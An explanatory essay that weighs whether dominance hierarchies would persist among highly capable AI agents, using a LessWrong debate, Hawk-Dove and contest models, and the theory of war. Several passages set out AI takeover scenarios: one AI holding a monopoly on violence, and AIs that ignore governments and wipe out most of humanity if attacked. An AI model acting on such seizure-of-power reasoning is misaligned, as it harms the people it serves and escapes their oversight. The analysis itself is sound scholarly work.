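# Would Dominance Hierarchies Survive in an Economy Run by Highly Capable AI Agents?

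## What is the dispute about?

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking within a group in which lower members regularly back down before higher ones, so that most conflicts end without a fight. Observers first described one among domestic chickens, and the older name, "pecking order", comes from the way a hen keeps her place by pecking the birds below her. Monkeys, hyenas, deer and many other birds have similar rankings. High-ranking animals usually get earlier access to food and mates. An animal that would lose most of its fights also benefits, because it avoids injury by giving way. How steep the hierarchy is varies a good deal between species, and groups with little to compete over may have hardly any ranking.

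People also make one another back down, and states do it on the largest scale. A state claims a monopoly on violence, meaning that only it may use force in its territory or license others to do so. Courts and tax offices ultimately depend on that claim, even if most people pay their taxes without any police involvement.

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and dealing with others. If such agents came to do most economic work, and dealt mainly with one another, the human dominance hierarchy, or the order of who yields to whom, might persist, pass to an AI, or break down. People disagree over which to expect, and did so sharply in the comments on John Wentworth's essay *Three Notions of "Power"*. Wentworth, who writes about how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, posted the essay on 30 October 2024 as johnswentworth on LessWrong, an online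 forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. His main opponent there was a commenter called tailcalled.

### Three kinds of power

Wentworth begins with Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more. Wentworth takes this to mean that the emperor had a great deal of dominance, but that it gave him little ability to get things from people through exchange.

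Wentworth uses "dominance" to mean a consistent order of aggression and backing down. If Bob backs down to Alice, and Carol backs down to Bob, then Carol will also back down to Alice. This isn't logically guaranteed, since three animals could form a circle in which each backs down to the next, and none would have a rank. But he argues that observers of animals and people find orders rather than circles, so each individual's rank, a single number, is enough to predict who will back down.

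His second case is Kevin Systrom, one of the founders of Instagram. Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees. Systrom presumably became very rich, but he had almost nobody to command. His power was bargaining power, the ability to get things from others through trade, which people usually measure in money. A single number can summarize this kind of power too, though for a different reason. With many traders and many goods, there is nearly always some way to move a little value from any one trader to any other. Supply and demand then set a price for everything, and each trader's position reduces to a budget. In a perfectly efficient market, that budget would determine what a trader could obtain, because doing something oneself would never be better than paying someone else to do it.

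The third case is meant to show that real markets fall short of that. In 1774, during a smallpox outbreak in England, the dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with the much milder cowpox. He knew that milkmaids sometimes caught cowpox from cows and that it protected them from smallpox for life. Edward Jenner popularised the same method some twenty years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year as Jesty's experiment. Despite his power and wealth, he could not have bought Jesty's remedy, because hardly anyone knew of it and a buyer could not have told it from the many fakes.

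Wentworth calls this third kind of power getting what you want. He does not think a single number can measure it, because skill at preventing smallpox does not convert into skill at reversing human ageing. He allows one possible exception, a general skill at solving problems that nobody yet understands, which would complement money by providing what money cannot buy. One commenter still thought the category too narrow, because a blacksmith who controls physical means such as ore, coal and a workshop can meet many kinds of needs without rare insight.

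A chain of command is an organisation in which superiors assign tasks to subordinates. It differs from all three, though the word "hierarchy" tends to hide the difference. A hen that leaves the grain when a stronger hen walks up is yielding to dominance. A collector who outbids the room at an auction is using bargaining power. An editor who sends a reporter to cover a trial is above the reporter in a chain of command, but the reporter can resign, and the arrangement works without fear on either side. Armies mix the types, since officers assign tasks and military courts punish refusal. Among AI agents, a chain of command can be as simple as one agent dividing a programming job among several others.

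### The exchange

Wentworth makes his claim about AI in only a few lines of the essay. He describes dominance as a "simple evolved hack" for avoiding damaging fights among creatures of limited intelligence, and doubts that more capable agents, whether AIs or cleverer humans, would rely on it much. He guesses that an AI taking over the world would see power more as trade and direct capability than as a place at the top of a dominance hierarchy, which is how people who imagine such a takeover tend to picture it.

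Tailcalled thought this was exactly backwards. In tailcalled's view, defence, law, taxes and public expenditure all rest on dominance, and intelligent agents will still need them. Abundant intelligence would instead change the third kind of power. When insight is very easy to get, a lack of it no longer stops anyone from getting what they want, and Jesty's advantage disappears.

Another commenter suggested that the answer depended on choices made now, and that hierarchies might "get smashed". Tailcalled replied that someone has to do the smashing, and that this person then holds the mandate of heaven, the right to rule that heaven confers in traditional Chinese doctrine. Zhu Di, for example, took the throne by overthrowing Zhu Yunwen. Wentworth agreed about literal smashing, but thought hierarchies were more likely to "cease to be a stable equilibrium", for instance if most economic activity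 shifted to AIs that coordinated with each other mostly without hierarchy.

A stable equilibrium is an arrangement that no party gains by leaving alone and that recovers from small disturbances. Suppose that a pile of grain is worth 10 to each of two hens, that losing a fight costs 30, and that the weaker hen would win one fight in five. If she fights, she can expect

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22,

whereas walking away costs her nothing and gains her nothing. So she walks away, and the stronger hen, who takes the grain unopposed, has no reason to stop claiming it. An occasional rash challenge will probably end in defeat and a return to the old pattern. Now let the cost of losing fall from 30 to 1. The weaker hen can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 from a fight, which beats walking away, and the habit of yielding no longer sustains itself. Nobody has overthrown anybody. A change in costs was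 enough, and Wentworth's suggestion needs only some change of this general sort, though not necessarily one that makes fighting more attractive. Better ways of settling claims could also do it.

Tailcalled replied that a society of AIs would need some sort of monopoly on violence to coordinate in this way, and that this would be "basically the same as a dominance hierarchy".

Wentworth rejected both halves of that. Humans in small and medium-sized groups often keep order through norms, which are shared rules that members uphold themselves, and through reputation, which is what others know about a person's past conduct and use to decide how to treat them. He thought these methods fail in large human groups at least partly because human cognition is limited, and mentioned Dunbar's number, an estimate, usually about 150, of how many relationships one person can maintain. AIs need not share that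 limit. Even if a monopoly on violence proved necessary, it might amount to a minimal state, a single enforcer that protects property and contracts and otherwise leaves everyone alone. There would then be one layer of dominance, with markets operating under it. Wentworth suspected that a government that wanted only resources would end up close to this arrangement, with moderate taxes, and that human governments don't because the people who run them crave dominance for its own sake.

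Tailcalled doubted that such a state could last among humans, because rivals more intent on dominance would overthrow it. For AIs, Tailcalled's objection was that the dominant AI would have no use for a market, since it could do everything itself. Wentworth disputed that rivals focused on dominance would be militarily stronger. He said that autocracies cannot keep up industrially with market economies, and that the industrial gap becomes a military one within a few years. Tailcalled replied that the United States deliberately maintains dominance over countries that put military strength before their citizens, and so is partly responsible for their weakness. Tailcalled added that Western states, with their high taxes and many regulations, are probably more dominance-oriented than states that leave rural farmers alone.

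By this stage the historical evidence could do little to settle the dispute, because both writers had the same rich Western countries in mind but classified them differently. Wentworth counted them as low in dominance, while tailcalled counted them as high.

### Two senses of "dominance"

Tailcalled noticed that Wentworth was using "dominance" in a different sense. Wentworth defines the ranking by the tendency to back off and regards that tendency as evolved psychology (dominance as yielding). Tailcalled treats backing off as only the main sign of dominance, and defines dominance itself as being credibly able and willing to make particular agents worse off, so that threats against them work (dominance as threat).

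The emperor's case looks different under the two definitions. If dominance is yielding, the ceremony seems to have gained Zhu Di little, since the envoys bowed and went home richer. If dominance is threat, it depends on what the emperor could do to those who defied him. One commenter pointed to the practice of executing an offender's relatives along with the offender, which put Chinese emperors among the people most to be feared. Another case is a person with a gun facing someone without one. One reader complained that this does not fit well with Wentworth's scheme, because the unarmed person may be shot whatever displays either of them makes. Under tailcalled's definition, it is a very clear case of dominance.

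Dominance in Tailcalled's sense is also more closely tied to trade than it is in the essay, since a robber can use a threat to get money and a rich man can use money to buy a gun. Tailcalled pictured two axes. Along the first, from weak to strong, dominance and bargaining power rise together. Along the second, from merchant to king, an agent trades one for the other. Zhu Di's expensive presents fit the second axis quite well, as wealth spent on submission. On that reading, they show what he was willing to pay for dominance, not that his dominance was worth little in trade.

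An argument about slavery involved the same ambiguity. One commenter held that dominating people takes so much time and effort that it collapses once something else works better, and that slavery ended because paid labour and machines made more economic sense. Tailcalled answered that Britain and the northern United States outlawed slavery and that state power keeps it outlawed. Both can be right about the causes. Industrial change may have made abolition attractive to the states that imposed it, but they still imposed it by law and, in the American case, by war. Abolition is therefore not an example of dominance, in the sense of threat, fading away on its own.

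The wider sense has a limit, which the thread nearly overlooked, because a threat needs a target that can understand it and change course. A commenter imagined AIs building factories on the sea floor or in the asteroid belt, ignoring the protests of human governments, and wiping out most of humanity if attacked. The commenter compared this to a person spraying a wasps' nest, or a bulldozer flattening an anthill the driver never noticed, and thought it had little to do with rulers and ruled. Tailcalled classed nearly all such scenes as dominance conflicts. Wentworth objected that if the word covers every kind of conflict, it might as well be replaced by "conflict". His objection has some merit, but it counts more against applying tailcalled's definition so broadly than against the definition itself, which excludes the bulldozer case because the driver makes no threat and the ants have no chance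 to yield.

Part of the dispute mostly disappears once the senses of "dominance" are distinguished. Wentworth explained that he included dominance in the essay mainly because most people intuitively understand power in terms of it, and that he expected those intuitions to mislead them about more powerful agents. Tailcalled considered human psychology "too epiphenomenal" to be worth modelling, an effect of the forces that matter rather than one of them. Tailcalled's argument does not depend on AIs having an instinct for rank. So even if Wentworth is right that capable agents will lack this instinct, threats might still govern how they treat one another.

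His comments, unlike the essay, do make claims about threats, and there the two disagree. They dispute whether very large numbers of agents can keep order without an enforcer, whether an enforcer produces further ranks beneath it, and whether a ruler who holds back will lose to one who does not. Another participant traced all of this to a single source: Wentworth thinks coordination is a bottleneck for humans but need not be for AIs, while tailcalled thinks fundamental limits make it hard for both. That seems a fair explanation of most of the exchange, though it leaves out what a ruler would want.

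The same difference determines how far a ruler can rely on threats. A ruler can seldom punish everyone, and so relies on punishing a few to frighten the rest. One commenter suspected that this would stop working once the average agent was clever enough to see the whole pattern of payoffs and coordinate with the others against the ruler. Nobody in the thread spelled out how they would coordinate. Another reader guessed that Wentworth was relying on unconventional decision theories, in which agents who understand each other's reasoning can cooperate without anyone to enforce it. Wentworth said these were one possibility, but his view did not depend on them.

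He defended it differently, by comparing markets with management and arguing that prices carry information no chief executive could gather. That argument is about chains of command, not violence. A firm can be badly run from the top without anyone in it threatening anyone else, and a market can run smoothly because courts enforce its contracts. Evidence that AI agents do better with prices than with managers would therefore neither support nor weaken tailcalled's claim about violence.

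### The possible outcomes

Human hierarchies might persist, and even grow steeper, with AI agents working for whoever is now at the top. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research directions posted on LessWrong, observes that holding power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. AI agents could be far more loyal. They would also let capital replace labour, and since fewer people own capital than supply labour, fewer people would control the work. Power could concentrate in this way without any one party gaining a decisive lead in AI, though such a lead would make the effect stronger.

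Tailcalled expected roughly one AI to hold the monopoly on violence. That AI might use all the resources of the solar system, leaving nobody to rank below it, or it might leave some for others. If it then fully protected the smaller agents from each other, they would mostly withdraw into their own affairs and the hierarchy would end. If it favoured some of them or left openings for aggression, the hierarchy would repeat itself among them. This forecast is more qualified than the earlier remark that a monopoly on violence and a dominance hierarchy are basically the same, and it brings tailcalled closer to Wentworth's minimal state than either of them noted.

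A third possibility is that AI agents organize themselves without a ruler, through norms, reputation, markets and commitment devices (ways for an agent to bind its future actions so that others can rely on it). Wentworth leaned this way. This leaves open what place people would have, because a group can have no ruler and still exclude outsiders.

Mixtures look at least as likely as any pure case. A human government might keep the monopoly on violence while agents settled nearly all their business by price and reputation. Several AIs might each rule a domain and deal with one another as states do, with nobody above them. The forecast also depends on how far ahead one looks. Tailcalled noted that if human property rights held up well enough, people would own most resources at the start, and the economy would take a while to move towards its long-run state.

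### How far the work has shifted

The dispute concerns a hypothetical economy in which AIs do most of the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the closest thing to a running measure of how well they could do it, a test in which AI agents attempt real, paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, but two other leading models in the same results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

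That is a very fast rise in ability, but the index does not measure how much work has moved from people to agents. The 41.3% is a share of test projects, not of jobs or output, and clients may keep hiring people for projects that an agent could do. The index also excludes work that someone has to do in person. It does not cover the other half of the supposition, that agents deal mainly with one another, because it does not measure whether agents can strike bargains and keep them, or what they do when another agent cheats. People could still own an agent that completed every project on the list, give it orders and keep the fee.

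## Why do dominance hierarchies form, and would more capable agents still need them?

Whether more capable agents would still need ranks depends on what ranks do for animals. Biologists usually study this with the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973.

### The Hawk-Dove game

Two equally strong animals compete for a prize worth 4. Each can play Hawk, which means fighting for the prize, or Dove, which means retreating if the other fights. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, while two Doves share it. When two Hawks meet, the winner gets 4 and the loser suffers an injury worth −10, so each gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average.

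| An animal's payoff | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| It plays Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| It plays Dove | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that the animals cannot tell one another apart. In a group of Doves, a lone Hawk gets 4 from each meeting while the others get 2, so Hawk spreads. In a group of Hawks, a lone Dove gets 0 while the others lose 3, so Dove spreads. The group settles at the share of Hawk play, p, at which both choices pay the same:

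−3p + 4(1 − p) = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4.

*Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* gives the stable share of Hawk play in the general case as the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury, provided that the loss is larger. With 40% Hawk play, every animal averages 1.2 per meeting, compared with 2 if they all shared peacefully. The 0.8 difference is the average loss from injuries, which occur in the 16% of meetings where both animals play Hawk.

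If the animals recognize one another and respect a ranking, the higher-ranked one plays Hawk and the lower-ranked one plays Dove. Nobody gets hurt, one of the two takes the 4, and the average payoff rises to 2. Yielding is the subordinate's best reply, because against a Hawk she gets 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting. The dominant animal has no reason to change either, because against a Dove he gets 4 by claiming the prize and 2 by sharing it.

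Payoffs vary widely around this average. If six animals form a linear ranking and meet equally often, the top one averages 4 per meeting, and those below average 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The bottom two would do better in a group without ranks, averaging 1.2, but neither can create such a group by starting fights on its own.

The ranking does not have to follow strength. Against an opponent that is certain to fight, an animal gains by fighting back only if it would win more than 10 fights in 14. So an animal that would win two fights in three should still yield if the other animals' habits have given it the lower rank. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* discusses a model by van Doorn and co-workers in which one stable outcome gives the higher rank to the loser of an earlier fight.

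A rule about who yields prevents the injuries, and a ranking is only one such rule. Another is respect for possession, which biologists call the Bourgeois strategy. An animal fights for what it holds and retreats from what another holds. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* uses the standard version, in which each animal is the owner in half of its meetings, so the average payoff is again 2 and no animal is permanently at the bottom. Agents that can talk could also take turns or toss a coin. These alternatives support Wentworth's view of dominance as a simple device that better ones could replace. A ranking requires only that animals recognize each other and remember what happened last time, whereas ownership requires them to agree on who owns what.

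### Ranks without an instinct for rank

In Wentworth's narrower sense of dominance, yielding comes from evolved psychology. Software agents have no such psychology unless somebody builds it in, so experiments with them can test whether ranks need it. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Rachum, Nakar and colleagues had groups of six agents play a game with the same structure as Hawk-Dove. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the agents' behaviour by trial and error to increase their reward. Each agent had its own neural network and could observe only which of the other five it was facing. A Hawk facing a Dove earned 5, and the Dove lost 2. Two Doves earned nothing, and two Hawks lost 10 each. The researchers trained 300 separate groups and counted one agent as dominant over another when it played Hawk much more often in their meetings.

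The groups settled into stable hierarchies, and most groups had one that no other group shared. The 300 groups produced 248 different patterns of who yielded to whom, and only 17 of these patterns contained a circle, such as A yielding to B, B to C, and C to A. Six agents form 15 pairs, which allows 32,768 patterns, and only 720 of these are straight rankings with no circles. If chance had decided who yielded in each pair, nearly all the groups would have had circles. But the particular straight ranking a group reached looks like luck, since 300 random draws from 720 rankings would give about 245 different ones.

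Rachum and colleagues also found that the more often they replaced the opponent's identity with a random number, the weaker the ranks became. In this experiment, then, a little more cognitive ability produced hierarchy instead of dissolving it. They also put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones. The untrained agents came to rank themselves as the original group had in about 80% of their pairs (the median result), compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to punishment. A trained agent keeps playing Hawk against those it used to dominate, and any that resist lose 10. Every agent except the lowest therefore enforces part of the ranking, without a ruler.

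These results are evidence that ranks don't depend on an instinct for rank, because rewards, recognition and learning were enough to produce them. Even among animals, instinct and learning may be hard to separate. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) presents a model in which evolution shapes traits such as how fast individuals learn, and individuals then learn from rewards and penalties whom to attack and whom to avoid.

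The experiment is much weaker evidence about highly capable agents. Its agents could not talk, trade, form alliances or remember whose turn it was, so they could not use most alternatives to a ranking. The payoffs also favoured inequality, because a Hawk and a Dove earned 3 between them and two Doves earned nothing. The ranks were also stable only when the agents learned slowly. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

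### Why rational parties fight

Ranks save animals from fights, so agents that wouldn't fight even without ranks would have less use for them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states with rational leaders ever go to war, given that war always wastes something. Suppose two states can either agree on how to divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any division that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than war.

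Fearon asks what stops the parties from reaching a settlement. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but he does not find this explanation very convincing because the parties can usually pay compensation or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon gives most weight to two other causes.

The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain by bluffing. If both feel sure of winning, each expects 100 − 20 = $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Talking does not solve this, because a weak state would make the same claims as a strong one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked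 immediately. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

The second cause is that the parties cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 case, suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of winning to 75%. A surprise attack is then worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 to whoever launches it. Each side therefore needs at least $55 to keep the peace, or $110 in total, and there is only $100 to divide.

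A change in relative strength creates the same difficulty over time. Suppose that two states, A and B, are competing for $100 every year, that money a year later counts for 90% as much, and that war costs each side $100. The whole stream of money is worth $1,000 today. A would win a war now with a probability of 30%, but from next year on with a probability of 80%. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = $600. If it waits, A can give it at most this year's $100. After that, A can push B down to what a war would then be worth to it, 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = $100, or $90 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most $190 to B, so it attacks. Both sides would do better if A gave B $65 a year for ever, which would be worth $650 to B and leave A with $350 instead of the $200 it can expect from war. But nothing would make A keep a promise to do so once it became the stronger side.

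Greater capability would remove some causes of fighting. Fearon notes that analysts with the same facts may still disagree about who would win a war because war is too complicated for them, a cause he does not count as fully rational. Better reasoners should disagree less. Private information is harder to get rid of, since agents that are better at detecting bluffs will probably face agents that are better at bluffing, and a secret plan of attack loses its value when its owner reveals it. The inability to make binding promises does not come from poor reasoning, since both states in the last example understood the situation perfectly. Patience makes fighting more likely in that case, because B fights to protect its later years, and an agent that cared little about them would have taken the $100. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to rivalry over AI and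 argues that private information and especially the inability to commit create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. AI agents may acquire ways of proving what they will do, but intelligence alone does not guarantee this.

Even if fighting ended, dominance in tailcalled's sense, the power to make threats work, would remain. In Fearon's simplest model, one side makes a demand and the other can accept it or fight. If both know all the facts, the first side demands as much as it can without making the other prefer war. Suppose the side making the demand is stronger and has a 90% chance of winning a $100 prize, and fighting would cost the weaker side $20. War is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 to the weaker side, so it will hand over the entire $100. Both sides avoid the costs of war, and the stronger side gives up nothing to do so.

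### Subordinates who combine

The weak can also join forces, a possibility that a two-party example leaves out. Human foragers seem to have done this. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) starts from the apparent anomaly that many small foraging societies are strikingly equal, while the African great apes and people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states have marked dominance hierarchies.

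In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that some members of foraging bands would like to dominate, but the rest of the band holds them down. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) describes the usual steps. When someone boasts or fails to share, the others tease him. If that fails, they shun him. Bands have even exiled or killed offenders.

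Most of the evidence comes from societies that anthropologists observed recently, so it is a weaker guide to prehistory. Rank also did not disappear altogether, since higher-status men tend to have more children among foragers, as they do among farmers and herders. Still, these bands show that a species with strong drives towards dominance can prevent one member from ruling the rest, even without a state.

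Forager bands give Wentworth only partial support, though, because they still keep the peace by threat. A review in American Scientist stresses that the subordinates have to act aggressively and vigilantly as a group. By tailcalled's definition, the band dominates the man who would like to dominate it. This is easier in a small band than it might be elsewhere, because everyone soon hears about a boast and no single forager can outfight all the others. Very capable agents might spread such news as quickly in a much larger group, but if one agent had more force than the rest put together, the others could not overcome that advantage by thinking.

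### Punishing a few to frighten the many

Most rulers have less force than that. The commenter suspects that punishing a few subjects would no longer work if subjects were clever enough to coordinate, and a small example can test this.

Suppose a ruler demands 5 from each of 1,000 subjects and can punish at most 10 of those who refuse, chosen at random, with a penalty of 100. Someone who refuses alone keeps 5 but loses 100. If all 1,000 refuse, each keeps 5 and has a 1% chance of punishment, an expected loss of 1, so each is better off by 4 on average than if all had obeyed. Refusing is better than obeying only when more than 200 subjects refuse, because at 200 the expected loss is exactly 5. General obedience and general revolt are therefore both stable, and what each subject expects of the others determines which occurs. Subjects who could all see this, and could count on one another to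 act on it, would revolt.

The ruler can respond by numbering his subjects from 1 to 1,000 and announcing that he will punish the ten rebels with the lowest numbers. Subjects 1 to 10 now know that they will be punished if they rebel, whatever anyone else does, so they obey. Subjects 11 to 20 can work this out and see that they would be the lowest-numbered rebels, so they obey too. The same reasoning applies to each following group, up to subject 1,000. The ruler has no more force than before and ends up punishing nobody.

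Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, used a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) to show how announcing an order of punishment can deter more people. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule and the authorities choose at random, each expects to lose $7.50, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, he obeys because the penalty would exceed the cost of obeying. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* that a similar method can restore order after it has broken down. The authorities concentrate on a few offenders until they comply, which frees capacity to deal with more.

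*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) proves the corresponding result for taxpayers. Random enforcement can lead to either general payment or general refusal, but if the government announces the order in which it will target people, general payment is the only outcome. The proof assumes that the government will carry out its threats and that everyone can follow a long chain of reasoning. The example above takes 100 steps, and laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely manage more than two or three. Greater intelligence helps the ruler here, because subjects clever enough to plan a joint revolt can also work out why the first ten will not take part, and why the rest will then stay out too.

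With ordinary people, a ruler can avoid the long chain by threatening one small group at a time. Kapon and colleagues tried this in 2021 in Jesús María, a fairly rich district of Lima, with 13,432 taxpayers who had missed a payment. The district could order only about 400 garnishments, or seizures of money from bank accounts, a month. It warned everyone in the control group at once and took action later. In the other group, it gave a firm deadline to a limited number of people at a time, and as they paid, it threatened the next in line. The district carried out almost the same number of garnishments in both groups, 533 under the new method and 531 under the old, but over five months the new method brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% after a correction for a few large payments.

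That is a useful gain, but the trial did not test the ruler's reply against organized resistance. These taxpayers were late paying, and nothing suggests they planned to refuse together. The threats were also more believable than many because the district had banned tax amnesties in the two previous years.

### What better reasoning would change

Subjects who can bind themselves to an agreement can overcome the ruler's announced order of punishment. If all 1,000 refuse to pay, they keep 5,000 between them, and the ruler can inflict losses of only 1,000. If each rebel pays 1 into a fund that gives 100 to each of the ten whom the ruler punishes, everyone, including those ten, comes out 4 ahead. But once the punishment is over, the other 990 have no reason to pay. Subject 1 will foresee this and obey, unless something forces the others to keep their word. Compensation also cannot make up for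 some penalties, such as death or the permanent deletion of an AI agent. Like Fearon's states, the subjects all understand the bargain that would suit them but may be unable to rely on it.

If they can rely on it, the result depends on how much force the ruler has. A penalty of 600 would let him inflict losses of 6,000, which is more than the whole revolt is worth, and no fund could make up for that. A much weaker ruler is safe if his subjects cannot coordinate. In the original example, he collects 5,000 but can do only 1,000 worth of damage. Better coordination would raise the force a ruler needs, but it would not make rule impossible.

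Limited cognition therefore explains much of what people recognize as dominance, including why animals settle disputes by fixed rank when taking turns would serve them equally well, why some parties fight after misjudging each other, and why a ruler can sometimes hold down subjects who are collectively much stronger than he is. Highly capable agents of roughly equal strength could probably do without most of this if they could also make binding promises. But the weaker side in Fearon's example gave up the $100 because it had a 10% chance of winning, and more intelligence would have given it a reason to refuse only by improving those odds.

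## Does coordination on a large scale need a monopoly on violence?

Tailcalled thinks a society of AIs would need a monopoly on violence. The classic argument for this view comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and it begins with parties of roughly equal strength.

### Hobbes and Weber

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, Hobbes observes that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Some attack for gain. Others attack for safety, because someone who expects a neighbour to strike may do better to strike first. Still others fight for reputation, over something as small as a word or a smile.

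For Hobbes, people are at war as long as they live without "a common power to keep them all in awe", even when they are not fighting. Nobody will plant a field if someone else is likely to take the harvest, and building and trade by sea fail for the same reason. An agreement to stop fighting does not help by itself, because the others can then attack whoever disarms first. Christmas explains in *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity* that people who could trust one another to keep such an agreement could already trust one another not to attack. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to submit to a sovereign who punishes those who break their word. Agents in some simulated societies have submitted to a sovereign in this way.

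AI agents may not care about reputation for its own sake, but that would remove only one of Hobbes's three causes of fighting. An agent without pride or malice could still attack to protect itself if it doubted what the other side would do. *War or peace?* (2006) argues that a group without a ruler typically contains both moderates, who most want peace, and dominators, who most want to exploit others. A moderate that cannot tell which kind it is facing has reason to be armed.

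Rough equality of power is a less safe assumption for AI agents than for people. A system that controlled most of the world's computing power might have nothing to fear from all the others combined. Hobbes's argument for a sovereign, which depends on rough equality, would then no longer apply, but that system would probably become sovereign anyway by conquest.

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory, which is now the standard definition. A government that cannot control its warlords does not meet it. People must also broadly accept the claim as rightful, which they rarely do with a gang's. The territorial part is hard to apply to AI agents, since one agent can run on computers in several countries at once. An enforcer over such agents would need some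 control over data centres across borders. Weber's definition does not settle whether a large society needs a state.

### What it costs to have no ruler

The economist Jack Hirshleifer turned Hobbes's problem into a model that shows how much is at stake. Two parties have 100 units of resources each and divide them between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each party's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting effort. If the first party spends F₁ on fighting and the second spends F₂, the first party gets

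F₁ / (F₁ + F₂) × (200 − F₁ − F₂).

If neither party fights, they produce 200 and can have 100 each. But a party that spends even a little on fighting when the other spends nothing takes almost the whole pool. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a lecture on models of this kind, notes that disarmament does not enforce itself, even when both sides prefer it. A low level of arms would not last either. If both spend 10, each gets 90, but a party that raises its spending to 35 gets about 121 and leaves the other with 34.

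The escalation stops when each party spends 50. At that point, one more unit of fighting would raise a party's share of the remaining 100 by half a percentage point, a gain of 0.5. It would also shrink the pool by 1, and the party would bear half of that loss. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither party has a reason to change its spending. Each ends up with 50 instead of 100, and their shares are still equal.

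How much each side puts into fighting depends on how decisive superior force is. Hirshleifer represents this decisiveness with a number, m, and raises each side's fighting effort to the power m before working out the shares. The example above has m = 1. In general, each side puts 100m/(1 + m) into fighting and ends up with 100/(1 + m).

| Decisiveness (m) | Share won with twice the rival's force | Each side's spending on fighting | What each side ends up with |
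|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 67 | 33 |
| 3 | 89% | 75 | 25 |

*Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and that such differences affect how large states become.

A high m can also end anarchy. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) treats anarchy as a fragile kind of order that lasts only if m is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum for survival. To see why m matters, suppose that each party always spends half its resources on fighting, that the shares they win become their resources for the next round, and that one party starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, its lead shrinks from 2 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, and then to 1.2 to 1. If m is 2, the lead grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, so one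 party soon has nearly everything and can rule the other.

A poorer party can resist this by spending a larger share of its resources on fighting. *The Paradox of Power*, by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, argues that weaker contenders often improve their position this way, and that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

The model also bears on whether states that care less about dominance lose to states that care more. Wentworth expected market economies to win, because industrial strength becomes military strength. Skaperdas shows how the opposite can happen. Suppose m is 1 and one party is four times as productive as the other in peaceful work but no better at making weapons. The more productive party gives up four times as much output as its rival for every unit it diverts to weapons, so it puts 42 units into fighting while its rival puts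 in 83. The more productive party ends up with 83 units of output, and its rival gets 167. Skaperdas sees a resemblance to the invaders from Central Asia who conquered richer, settled states, but warns against taking the result too literally. The result would probably not hold if the same AI agents and factories could make weapons as efficiently as everything else.

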